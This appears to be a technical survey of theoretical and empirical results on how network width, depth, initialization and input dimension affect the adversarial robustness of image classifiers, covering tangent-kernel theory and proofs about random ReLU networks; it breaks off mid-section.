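# How width, depth and initialization affect the robustness of trained neural networks: what the theory says

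## What is being asked, and what must one know first?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a label. In many trained networks, a very small, carefully chosen change to the input makes the label wrong, even where a person would see no difference between the two images. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and a network is robust to the extent that it resists these changes. Researchers have studied mathematically how robustness depends on the network's width, its depth and the size of its random starting weights, all of which an engineer chooses before training.

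Published theorems about width appear to contradict each other. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares the two sides. Huang and colleagues (2021), Wu and colleagues (2021) and Hassani and Javanmard (2022) concluded that making a network larger can damage its robustness, while Bubeck and Sellke (2021) argued that a network needs a great many parameters to be robust. Some of this conflict is only apparent, because a proof that small networks cannot be robust does not establish whether training will find a robust network among the large ones. Much of the remaining conflict arises because the papers measure robustness differently. Some bound the network's worst response to any change of input, others its average response to random noise, and one of these can grow while the other stays flat.

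### The network and its starting weights

In a fully connected network, every unit computes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer before it and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The usual choice in this literature is the ReLU, $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$. Without added constants (biases), the whole network is

$$f(x)=W_L\,\phi\big(W_{L-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x))\big).$$

The input $x$ has $d$ coordinates, so $d$ is 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each hidden layer has $m$ units, the width, and the output has $o$ coordinates. A two-class problem needs only one output, whose sign gives the label. The depth $L$ is the number of weight matrices, as in Zhu and colleagues, so there are $L-1$ hidden layers. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) and *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and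 Yang, 2026) instead use $L$ for the number of hidden layers.

Training starts from independent Gaussian weights with mean zero. Three choices of variance recur:

| Initialization | First layer | Hidden layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | $1/d$ | $1/m$ | $1/m$ |
| He | $2/d$ | $2/m$ | $2/m$ |
| NTK | $2/m$ | $2/m$ | $1/o$ |

The factor 2 compensates for the ReLU. If a hidden layer with weight variance $\beta^2$ receives a vector $h$, each weighted sum has variance $\beta^2\|h\|^2$. The ReLU halves the expected square, so the squared length of the output of all $m$ units is on average $m\beta^2\|h\|^2/2$. With $\beta^2=2/m$, the expected squared length stays the same from layer to layer. With LeCun's $1/m$, it halves at each layer, so the output of a deep network shrinks toward zero.

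He and NTK initialization treat the hidden layers alike but give outputs of different size. For an input of length 1 and a single output, the same calculation gives a typical output of $\sqrt{2/d}$ under He and 1 under NTK. A reader comparing bounds across papers has to check this scale and also the input length, since some authors take $\|x\|=1$ and others $\|x\|=\sqrt d$. Many papers also write each weight as a fixed scale factor times a trainable number initialized from a standard Gaussian, and call this the NTK parameterization. According to Lee and colleagues, this parameterization changes training only through a width-dependent factor in each layer's learning rate.

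### Perturbations and three ways to measure sensitivity

An attacker may add to the input $x$ any vector $\delta$ whose norm is at most a budget $\epsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget lets every pixel change a little at once. A vector with $\ell_\infty$ norm $\epsilon$ can therefore have length up to $\epsilon\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) gives $\epsilon=8/255$ as a typical $\ell_\infty$ budget on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which allows a length of up to about 1.7.

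Close to $x$ the network is approximately linear, $f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$, where $\nabla f(x)$ is the input gradient, the derivative with respect to the input and not the weights. The shortest $\delta$ that brings this expression to zero points along the gradient and has length

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}.$$

This is the first-order adversarial distance. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. The formula is exact only if the network is linear out to the decision boundary, the surface where $f$ changes sign.

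The Lipschitz constant is the largest value of $|f(x)-f(x')|/\|x-x'\|$ over all pairs of inputs. No perturbation shorter than $|f(x)|$ divided by the Lipschitz constant can change the sign of $f(x)$. This guarantee can be pessimistic, because one steep region far from any real image can determine the constant for the whole network.

Zhu and colleagues chose an average instead. Their perturbation stability is

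$$\mathscr P(f,\epsilon)=\mathbb E\,\big\|\nabla f(x)^{\top}(\hat x-x)\big\|_2,$$

where $\hat x$ is a uniformly random point in the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$, and the expectation runs over inputs, perturbations and (for lazy training, explained below) random weights. The name misleads slightly: a larger value means a less stable network.

Only the first-order distance accounts for the size of the output. Suppose we take one draw of Gaussian numbers and scale it once by LeCun's rule and once by He's. Each LeCun matrix is the He matrix divided by $\sqrt2$, and multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so the LeCun network equals the He network times $2^{-L/2}$. Before training, the two networks therefore give every input the same label and have the same decision boundary, but at depth 20 the LeCun network's Lipschitz constant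 and perturbation stability are about a thousand times smaller. A bound on either quantity may thus improve with depth only because the output shrinks, without the labels becoming any harder to change. This is relevant to the theorem of Zhu and colleagues about depth and initialization.

### The gap between a random and a worst direction

Write $g$ for the input gradient at some point. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ along $g$ changes the output, to first order, by $\epsilon\|g\|$. Now let the direction be a uniformly random unit vector $v$. By symmetry each coordinate of $v$ has mean square $1/d$, so

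$$\mathbb E\,(g\cdot v)^2=\frac{\|g\|^2}{d},$$

and the typical change is only $\epsilon\|g\|/\sqrt d$. With 3,072 coordinates that is a factor of 55.

Random noise must be about $\sqrt d$ times longer than the best attack before it changes the label, so resistance to noise is weak evidence of resistance to attack. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a result of this form for linear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the comparison to other kinds of noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to curved decision boundaries, on the condition that curvature times the distance to the boundary is at most of order $1/d$. They also showed that an attacker who can search only a random subspace of dimension $k$ needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/k}$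 times the worst-case distance. An attacker limited to a hundredth of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times longer than the best one.

This gap does not explain the disagreement about width, because the factor $\sqrt d$ depends on neither the width $m$ nor the depth $L$. For a network with one output, rotational symmetry makes perturbation stability equal to $\epsilon$ times the average gradient length times a constant that depends only on $d$, roughly $0.8/\sqrt d$. If the average gradient length grows with width, perturbation stability therefore grows at the same rate. As far as width and depth are concerned, perturbation stability differs from the Lipschitz constant only because it is an average over the data, while the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over the whole input space.

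### An identity for ReLU networks without biases

At a given input, each ReLU either passes its sum on or replaces it with zero. One can record this in diagonal matrices $D_l$ with entries 1 and 0, and the network becomes a plain product,

$$f(x)=W_LD_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots D_1W_1\,x.$$

Unless some unit sits exactly at its switching point, the matrices $D_l$ stay the same for all inputs near $x$. The product in front of $x$ is then the input gradient (written as a row), and so

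$$f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x.$$

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves the identity differently. It starts from the fact that $f(kx)=kf(x)$ for every $k\ge0$ and differentiates both sides with respect to $k$ at $k=1$.

Substituting it into the first-order distance gives

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\angle(x,\nabla f(x))|.$$

So the distance is at most the length of the input, and the angle between the input and the gradient determines how much smaller it is. If the gradient pointed in a direction unrelated to $x$, the cosine would be about $1/\sqrt d$ and the distance about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, a small fraction of the input's length. Whether random networks behave this way has to be proved.

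Biases add a term to the identity, the sum of each bias times the derivative of $f$ with respect to it. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, when $\|x\|$ is large enough, the gradient of a random ReLU network is with high probability very close to that of the same network with its biases set to zero.

### Lazy training and the tangent kernel

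The identity holds for any weights, trained or not, but it does not show which weights training will find. For that, theorists mostly rely on one approximation. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $\theta_0$ for their starting values, and expand the network in the weights:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$ but still nonlinear in $x$. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, coined the term "lazy training" for the case where the network and this linearization stay close throughout training.

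A two-layer network, $f(x)=m^{-1/2}\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$ with a smooth nonlinearity $\sigma$, shows why width can produce this. The derivative of $f$ with respect to one unit's weights is of order $m^{-1/2}$. If all $m$ units move by about $m^{-1/2}$ in directions that bring the output closer to the label, the output changes by about $m\cdot m^{-1/2}\cdot m^{-1/2}=1$, which is enough to fit the label. The second-order error per unit is of order $m^{-1/2}\cdot m^{-1}$, so the total error over all units is of order $m^{-1/2}$ and vanishes as the network widens.

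Chizat and colleagues argued that the underlying cause is scale and not width as such. For squared loss with labels $y$, training is lazy when

$$\|f_0-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2f_0\|}{\|Df_0\|^2}\ll1,$$

where $f_0$ is the vector of starting outputs and $Df_0$ and $D^2f_0$ are its first and second derivatives in the weights. Multiplying the model's output by a large factor $\alpha$ shrinks the left side like $1/\alpha$, provided the starting output stays bounded. In a bias-free ReLU network of depth $L$, multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^L$, so large starting weights lead into the lazy regime at any width. Small enough ones lead out of it, towards feature learning, in which the hidden layers' representations change substantially.

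Under the linearization, everything about training passes through the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of the weight gradients at two inputs:

$$K_\theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

The chain rule explains its role. When the weights follow the gradient of the squared loss on examples $(x_i,y_i)$ in continuous time, with learning rate $\eta$, the output at any input $x$ obeys

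$$\frac{d}{dt}f_t(x)=-\eta\sum_i K_{\theta_t}(x,x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

Each training error thus pulls on the output at $x$ with a strength that the kernel sets. Computed for an actual finite network at a given moment, this is the empirical NTK; it depends on the random draw and drifts during training. As the width goes to infinity, with suitable scaling, it converges to a fixed kernel $K$ that no longer depends on the draw or on time. For two layers, in the scaling of Cagnetta and colleagues,

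$$K(x,x')=c\,\mathbb E_w\Big[\sigma(u)\sigma(u')+\sigma'(u)\sigma'(u')\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}\Big],\qquad u=\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt d},\quad u'=\frac{w\cdot x'}{\sqrt d},$$

with $w$ a standard Gaussian vector and $c$ a normalizing constant. The first term comes from training the last layer and the second from training the first layer. A random features model keeps the first layer at its random values and trains the last layer alone, so its kernel has only the first term, and for it the linearization is exact at every width. Some authors use the phrase more broadly, for any linearized network, with the weight gradients as the features.

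With a fixed kernel and squared loss the equation has a closed solution. Let $X$ be the training inputs, $Y$ their labels and $K(X,X)$ the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. If the network starts at zero output, it converges to

$$f_\infty(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y,$$

which is ordinary kernel regression. This predictor is also the minimum-norm interpolant, the function of smallest norm in the kernel's function space that fits every label exactly. Its input gradient is $\sum_i c_i\nabla_xK(x,x_i)$ with $c=K(X,X)^{-1}Y$, so depth and initialization affect robustness here entirely through the kernel.

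Making the network's output start at zero requires a special construction, such as subtracting two networks with identical starting weights, which Hou and colleagues call mirror initialization. Without such a construction, Lee and colleagues' solution has a second term, the random starting function minus the kernel's fit to its values at the training points. This term is zero at the training points, but its slope there may not be, and an attacker can use that slope.

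### When the approximation is justified

The theorem of Lee and colleagues assumes squared loss, a smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of $K(X,X)$ above zero, and a learning rate below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. For a fixed input, the gap between the network and its linearization then stays of order $m^{-1/2}$ throughout training. This result holds depth and the training set fixed while the width grows. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the error grew with the number of training examples. Hanin and Nica, and Seleznova and Kutyniok, showed that when depth is large relative to width, the kernel itself varies widely from one random initialization to the next. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) review these results in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, some outputs keep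 growing without limit, so the gap between the network and its linearization can grow late in training.

Proofs of neural tangent kernel theory require networks many orders of magnitude wider than those that agree with the theory in experiments. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, checked a convergence theorem for two-layer networks in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The theorem applies to smooth bounded nonlinearities, which exclude the ReLU. The width it requires grows like the fourth power of the number of examples divided by the fourth power of the smallest kernel eigenvalue, and already exceeds $10^{15}$ units for 16 inputs in 8 dimensions. This width is sufficient, but surely more than is needed. Lee and colleagues found close agreement with the theory for a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units on 256 images,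 and for a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. However, Chizat and colleagues observed that commonly used convolutional networks lose accuracy when forced into the lazy regime, and doubted that lazy training explains their success.

Even where the linearization predicts a network's outputs well, results about adversarial perturbations need separate arguments. A bound on the error at each fixed input does not bound the error in the input gradient, because a small error can still change rapidly as the input changes.

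The kernel formula also assumes that the training inputs stay put. In adversarial training, the most common defence, they do not. It replaces the usual loss with a worst case,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. In practice the inner maximum comes from a few steps of projected gradient descent: move the input in the direction that raises the loss, return it to the allowed ball if it has left, and repeat. The weights then take a step against the perturbed examples. Since the perturbations depend on the current weights, each step of training changes the data for the next one, and the closed solution above no longer applies as it stands.

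## How large is the input gradient of an untrained network?

Before training, a network's weights are independent random numbers, so one can calculate the average size of its input gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) did this for He-type initialization in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They found that each coordinate of the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, where $d$ is the input dimension, whatever the network's width, depth or arrangement of layers. The $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its $d$ coordinates, therefore grows as $\sqrt d$. To first order, an $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget $\epsilon$ changes the output by $\epsilon$ times this norm, so random networks become more sensitive as images get larger.

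### One unit with many inputs

A single linear unit $o=w\cdot x$ with $d$ inputs has input gradient $w$. An attacker who may change each pixel by $\epsilon$ raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the others, which changes $o$ by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed this explanation of adversarial examples in 2014, expected this sum to grow in proportion to $d$.

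Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the rate to $\sqrt d$. Under standard initialization, a unit with $d$ inputs has weights of variance proportional to $1/d$, so a typical weight has size $1/\sqrt d$ and the absolute values of all $d$ weights add up to about $\sqrt d$. Keeping the sensitivity the same at every image size would require weights that shrink as $1/d$, but then the unit's output would shrink too.

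### Counting paths through a deep network

In a deep ReLU network, the derivative of the output with respect to one pixel is a sum over paths. A path runs from the pixel through one unit in each hidden layer to the output. It contributes the product of the weights along it if every ReLU on the way passes its sum on, and zero otherwise:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{p:\,x_i\to f}\sigma_p\prod_{w\in p}w,\qquad \sigma_p\in\{0,1\}.$$

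We find the typical size by squaring this sum and averaging over the random weights. Two different paths from the same pixel separate at some unit and continue along different weights. These weights have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so the product of the two paths averages to zero, and only the squares of single paths remain.

Suppose there are two hidden layers with $m_1$ and $m_2$ units. Each path has three weights, of variance $2/d$, $2/m_1$ and $2/m_2$, and passes two ReLUs, each open with probability one half. Its mean square is

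$$\frac2d\cdot\frac2{m_1}\cdot\frac2{m_2}\cdot\frac14=\frac{2}{d\,m_1m_2}.$$

There are $m_1m_2$ such paths, so the widths cancel and the total is $2/d$. A third hidden layer of $m_3$ units would multiply the number of paths by $m_3$ and divide the mean square of each by $m_3$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also count a ReLU at the output, which removes the factor 2 and leaves $1/d$.

For less regular layouts, the proof uses a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing among each unit's incoming connections with equal probability. The probability of a given path is the product of 1/(number of inputs) over its units, and in the paper's calculation this equals the path's mean square. Since every walk ends at some pixel, the probabilities of all paths from all pixels add up to 1. The expected squared length of the gradient is therefore 1 for any layout, and if all pixels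 are connected alike, each coordinate has an expected square of $1/d$.

The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Each ReLU passes half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and no path visits a layer twice.
- Each weight has mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent.
- Two different weights attached to the same unit are uncorrelated.
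- Every pixel's paths pass through the same collection of input counts.

He initialization guarantees the three assumptions about weights. The assumption about ReLUs is only an approximation, because the weights determine which ReLUs are open, but the paper calls it a very good one. Convolutional networks satisfy the last assumption except near the image's edges. Without that assumption, the result for the gradient's length still holds, but pixels may contribute unequally to it. The theorems do not cover residual networks, whose layers also pass their inputs on unchanged.

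Average pooling, which replaces a block of $a$ values by their mean, is an exception to the rule that layout does not matter. Its fixed weights of $1/a$ are smaller than random weights of size about $1/\sqrt a$, so each pooling layer divides the gradient by $\sqrt a$. If a network reduced the whole image to one value per channel by averaging alone, the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm would not grow with $d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 networks of each kind on CIFAR-10 and found that those with average pooling were more robust than those with strided convolutions (which skip positions) or max pooling, at nearly the same accuracy. The benefit was smaller than predicted, and the gradients of the average-pooling networks were about ten times larger after training than before.

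### A worked example, and the case of $\ell_2$ attacks

Enlarging a colour image from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 raises $d$ from 3,072 to 150,528, a factor of 49. Each coordinate of the gradient becomes 7 times smaller, but there are 49 times as many, so the $\ell_1$ norm becomes 7 times larger. If the gradient has length 1 and its coordinates are roughly Gaussian, the $\ell_1$ norm rises from about 44 to about 310. To first order, an attack that changes every pixel by 8/255 then moves the output by 1.4 on the small image and 9.7 on the large one.

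The output does not grow with resolution. Its typical size is about one half at both resolutions for images with a root-mean-square brightness of one half. The attack's effect therefore grows relative to the output, so the labels should also become easier to change. Proving that a small step reaches a different label is harder, because the gradient can change along the step.

For $\ell_2$ attacks, the relevant quantity is the gradient's length, which does not depend on $d$. A perturbation of fixed length therefore has the same effect at every resolution. However, a fixed length spread over more pixels changes each of them less. A change of $\epsilon_\infty$ in every pixel has length $\epsilon_\infty\sqrt d$, so its effect again grows as $\sqrt d$. The same happens for any $\ell_p$ attack with $p\ge1$. The budget becomes $\epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$, the relevant gradient norm is $\ell_q$ with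 $1/p+1/q=1$, and the effect is

$$\epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}\cdot d^{1/q-1/2}=\epsilon_\infty\sqrt d.$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues justify this budget by holding the ratio of the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm to the image's constant. The average squared pixel value of a natural image hardly depends on its resolution, so the image's norm grows as $\sqrt d$, and the perturbation's must grow at the same rate. This is a convention about which changes are equally visible. With a fixed $\ell_2$ budget, there is no dependence on $d$.

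### Measurements on trained networks

The assumptions about the weights no longer hold after training, so only experiments can show whether the $\sqrt d$ law still does. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues first checked whether gradients account for vulnerability. They trained convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, some with a penalty on the input gradient and others on attacked images, and varied the strength of the penalty or attack. They measured how often an attack within 0.5% of the brightness range changed the predicted label. Whatever the training method, networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable.

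One experiment varied $d$ by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256, copying adjacent pixels to fill the space. The networks had eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters at every size, and their filters were spread out on larger images so that each covered a similar part of the picture. After ordinary training, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient on test images grew linearly with $\sqrt d$, which rises eightfold from 32 to 256 pixels per side. Vulnerability also rose, while accuracy without an attack was the same at every size.

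Adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size, and strong enough training removed it. To first order, training on equal parts clean and attacked images is the same as adding the penalty

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_q$$

to the ordinary loss, so it acts directly on the quantity that grows with $d$. Accuracy began to suffer at about the strength where the dependence disappeared, a training budget near 0.01% of the brightness range. At all four image sizes, the networks offered nearly the same choices between accuracy and robustness, as if adversarial training had first shrunk the images back to 32 by 32.

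The attacks in these experiments were very small. The resolution tests used a budget of 0.08% of the brightness range, about 40 times smaller than the usual 8/255. A linear approximation works best for small steps, so gradients may not match vulnerability as closely at the usual budget. Even with these small attacks, the gradient at the original image was on average only half as large as the gradients around it for the largest images.

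### Gradients away from the training data

After about 50 passes through the data, the gradient norms on training images fell steadily and no longer depended on image size, even without regularization. On test images, they rose and continued to scale as $\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that training reduces the gradients only near the training examples, and that elsewhere they tend to return to the large values they had at random initialization.

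On the 256-pixel images, with little or no regularization, the test error kept falling throughout training, but the cross-entropy loss on test images began to rise after 40 to 50 epochs, and vulnerability rose with it. The last gains in accuracy therefore came with a considerable drop in robustness, and stopping earlier avoided much of that drop.

The comparison between training and test images is weaker evidence for a return to initialization than it looks, because it uses the gradient of the loss. For cross-entropy this is

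$$\nabla_x\ell=\sum_k q_k\,(\nabla f_k-\nabla f_c),$$

where $f_k$ is the output for class $k$, $q_k$ is the probability the network assigns to that class and $c$ is the correct class. If $q_c$ is close to 1, the sum is small however steep the outputs are. A network usually fits its training images with more confidence than new ones, so part of the gap would appear even if the outputs were equally steep at both. Measuring the gradients of the outputs themselves would separate the two effects.

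### More pixels without more information

Copying pixels adds coordinates to an image but no information, so it is odd that it should make classification more fragile. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already objected to the original argument of Goodfellow and colleagues on similar grounds. They argued that the effect of the perturbation, $w\cdot\delta$, grows with the number of pixels, but so does the unit's response to the image, $w\cdot x$, so the ratio stays constant. They tested this by training a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 and at 200 pixels per side. Fooling it on 99% of the test digits took perturbations of length 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger, so the required length grew nearly in proportion to the length of the image vectors.

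Both calculations are right, but for different weights. With independent random weights, the terms of $w\cdot x$ mostly cancel and the response stays the same size as $d$ grows, while an attacker can choose $\delta$ so that all the terms of $w\cdot\delta$ add up. At both resolutions, Tanay and Griffin's trained weights looked like the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. Such weights are correlated with the image, so the response grows with $d$ along with the effect of the attack. Whether the $\sqrt d$ law holds for a trained network therefore depends on how closely training aligns the weights with the structure of the images.

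Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that enlarging images by copying pixels need not make classifiers easier to fool. They replaced each pixel of the MNIST handwritten digits with a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels. Every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to perturbations of length $\epsilon$ on some share of the images if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable to perturbations of length $b\epsilon$ on the same share. One can see why by averaging each block before classifying, which shrinks any perturbation by at least a factor of $b$. Networks trained in the ordinary way did not learn such a solution and became far easier to fool as the digits grew. With adversarial training, the tolerated perturbation doubled each time the side length doubled, as the theorem allows.

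This agrees with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' view that the vulnerability comes from the classifier, not the images. To address the concern about copied pixels, they also tested images with real detail, taking about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes at 256 by 256 pixels and shrinking them to get the smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on image size much as before. But adversarial training now gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so it benefited from the extra detail.

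*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves that surplus coordinates can make a trained network vulnerable. The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence on clustered data that vary in far fewer directions than there are coordinates. The weights also pick up noise and fixed offsets in the surplus directions. This does not affect accuracy on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit it, and the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation needed to change a label tends to zero as the number of surplus directions grows. Melamed and colleagues (2023) had instead attributed the vulnerability to starting weights that training leaves unchanged in those directions, which is closer to the idea of a return to initialization. Haldar and colleagues reply that these leftover weights become negligible if training continues to convergence,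 though they concede that real training stops earlier.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, repeated the resolution test on a larger scale. They shrank detailed images from three collections to between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks, each at one size and some with defences. For each network they found the mean squared pixel change that sufficed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the results were:

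| Images | 64 by 64 | 400 by 400 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food photographs | $3.2\times10^{-4}$ | $5.7\times10^{-5}$ | 5.6 times |
| Vegetable seeds | $6.7\times10^{-4}$ | $4.3\times10^{-5}$ | 15 times |
| AI-generated images, sorted by generator | $7.1\times10^{-5}$ | $3.1\times10^{-6}$ | 23 times |

If the required change per pixel fell as $1/\sqrt d$, its mean square would fall as $1/d$, a 39-fold reduction over this range. The most robust networks all showed a smaller reduction. Among the eight undefended networks for food and generated images, the reduction ranged from about 6-fold to 130-fold, and six of the eight were below 39-fold. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported on real images, but the $\sqrt d$ rate is at best a rough guide to trained networks. These networks were also far from random, since all were built on models pretrained on other images. Their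 adversarial training used the smallest perturbation that fooled the network rather than the worst one within a fixed radius.

The same experiments count against a rival geometric explanation. Shafahi and colleagues also proved that in high dimension any classifier must have adversarial examples, provided no class concentrates its probability too heavily in a small part of image space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated each class's volume and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows, fast enough to make the theorem's bound vacuous. Vulnerability still rose with resolution, and they leave open whether the cause is geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of the networks.

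## Why do random ReLU networks have adversarial examples so close to their inputs, and does lazy training remove them?

In an untrained network, the input gradient points in a direction almost unrelated to the input, so the first-order adversarial distance is only about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. Four papers published between 2020 and 2022 prove that the output does change sign at about this distance. Fix any input $x$ and then draw the weights at random. With high probability there is a perturbation $\delta$ that flips the sign and satisfies

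$$\|\delta\|\le C\,\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d},$$

where $C$ depends on the depth and on the failure probability one accepts, and in the earliest of the four results also on $\log d$.

Ignoring the constant, this is 1.8% of the input's length for a 32 by 32 colour image ($d=3{,}072$) and 0.26% for a 224 by 224 image ($d=150{,}528$). If the image has a root-mean-square brightness of one half, the perturbation changes a typical pixel by 0.009 in the small image and 0.0013 in the large one. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the change in the large image is a third of a step.

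These theorems need no assumption about the data. They hold with probability close to 1 for each fixed input, so a typical random network is vulnerable at most inputs from any distribution. Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first of them in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* and contrasted it with geometric arguments like that of Shafahi and colleagues, which cover every classifier but only for certain data distributions. Theorems about random networks also apply to tasks that some other classifier could solve robustly. Daniely and Schacham consider these the interesting cases, because people recognize images without being fooled by adversarial perturbations.

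### The proof for two layers

The argument is easiest to follow for two layers. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x),$$

where the coordinates of each $w_j$ are independent Gaussians of variance $1/d$ and each $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input has length $\sqrt d$, so every sum $w_j\cdot x$ is a standard Gaussian. In this scaling $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ equals 1, and one has to show that a step of constant length flips the sign. The proof establishes three facts.

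1. The output is of order 1. It is a sum of $m$ terms of size about $1/\sqrt m$ with independent random signs, so it is approximately Gaussian. For the ReLU its variance is $1/2$.

2. The gradient is also of order 1. It is the sum of $a_jw_j/\sqrt m$ over the open units, those with $w_j\cdot x>0$. Split each $w_j$ into a part along $x$ and a part perpendicular to $x$. For Gaussian vectors these parts are independent, and only the part along $x$ decides whether the unit is open. Even when we know which units are open, the perpendicular part of the gradient is therefore a Gaussian vector with a uniformly random direction. Its squared length is close to the share of open units, $1/2$.

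3. The gradient barely changes along the step. Take the step $\delta=h\,\nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, which would change the output by exactly $h$ if the network were linear. The error satisfies
$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)-h|\le|h|\,\sup_{\|v\|\le\|\delta\|}\frac{\|\nabla f(x+v)-\nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$
If the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its length, the output changes by at least $0.9|h|$.

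Setting $h = -2f(x)$ then flips the sign of the network's output. The step has length $|h|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, which is of order 1.

The same facts give the constant for a wide ReLU network. The output variance and the squared gradient length are both $1/2$, so the first-order distance behaves like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian. A gradient step of length 0.67 flips the sign half the time, and one of length 1.96 does so 95% of the time. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) has a formula for the limiting success probability that gives the same values. The two steps are 1.2% and 3.5% of the input's length at $d=3{,}072$, and 0.17% and 0.51% at $d=150{,}528$.

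An attacker cannot do much better than this. If the gradient stays nearly constant throughout a ball around $x$, no perturbation $\delta$ inside the ball changes the output by much more than $\|\delta\|\,\|\nabla f(x)\|$. Changing the label therefore requires a perturbation nearly as long as the first-order distance, so for a random two-layer network, perturbations well below $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ usually leave the label unchanged.

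### Why the ReLU makes the proof harder

With a smooth nonlinearity, the second derivative of $f$ controls how fast the gradient changes. It is about $1/d$ in any fixed direction, and its largest value over all directions is about $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. A step of length 1 therefore changes the gradient by only about $1/\sqrt d$, and the network stays close to linear until the step is about as long as the input.

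A ReLU has no derivative at its switching point, and the network's gradient jumps whenever a unit opens or closes. A perturbation of length $R$ in a fixed direction perpendicular to $x$ changes each sum $w_j\cdot x$ by about $R/\sqrt d$, so only units whose sum is already that close to zero can switch. Their share is about $R/(\pi\sqrt d)$. Each switched unit adds or removes an independent random vector of length about $1/\sqrt m$, so the squared length of the gradient's change is about equal to this share. For $R=1$ and $d=3{,}072$, about 0.6% of the units switch and the gradient changes by about 11% of its length.

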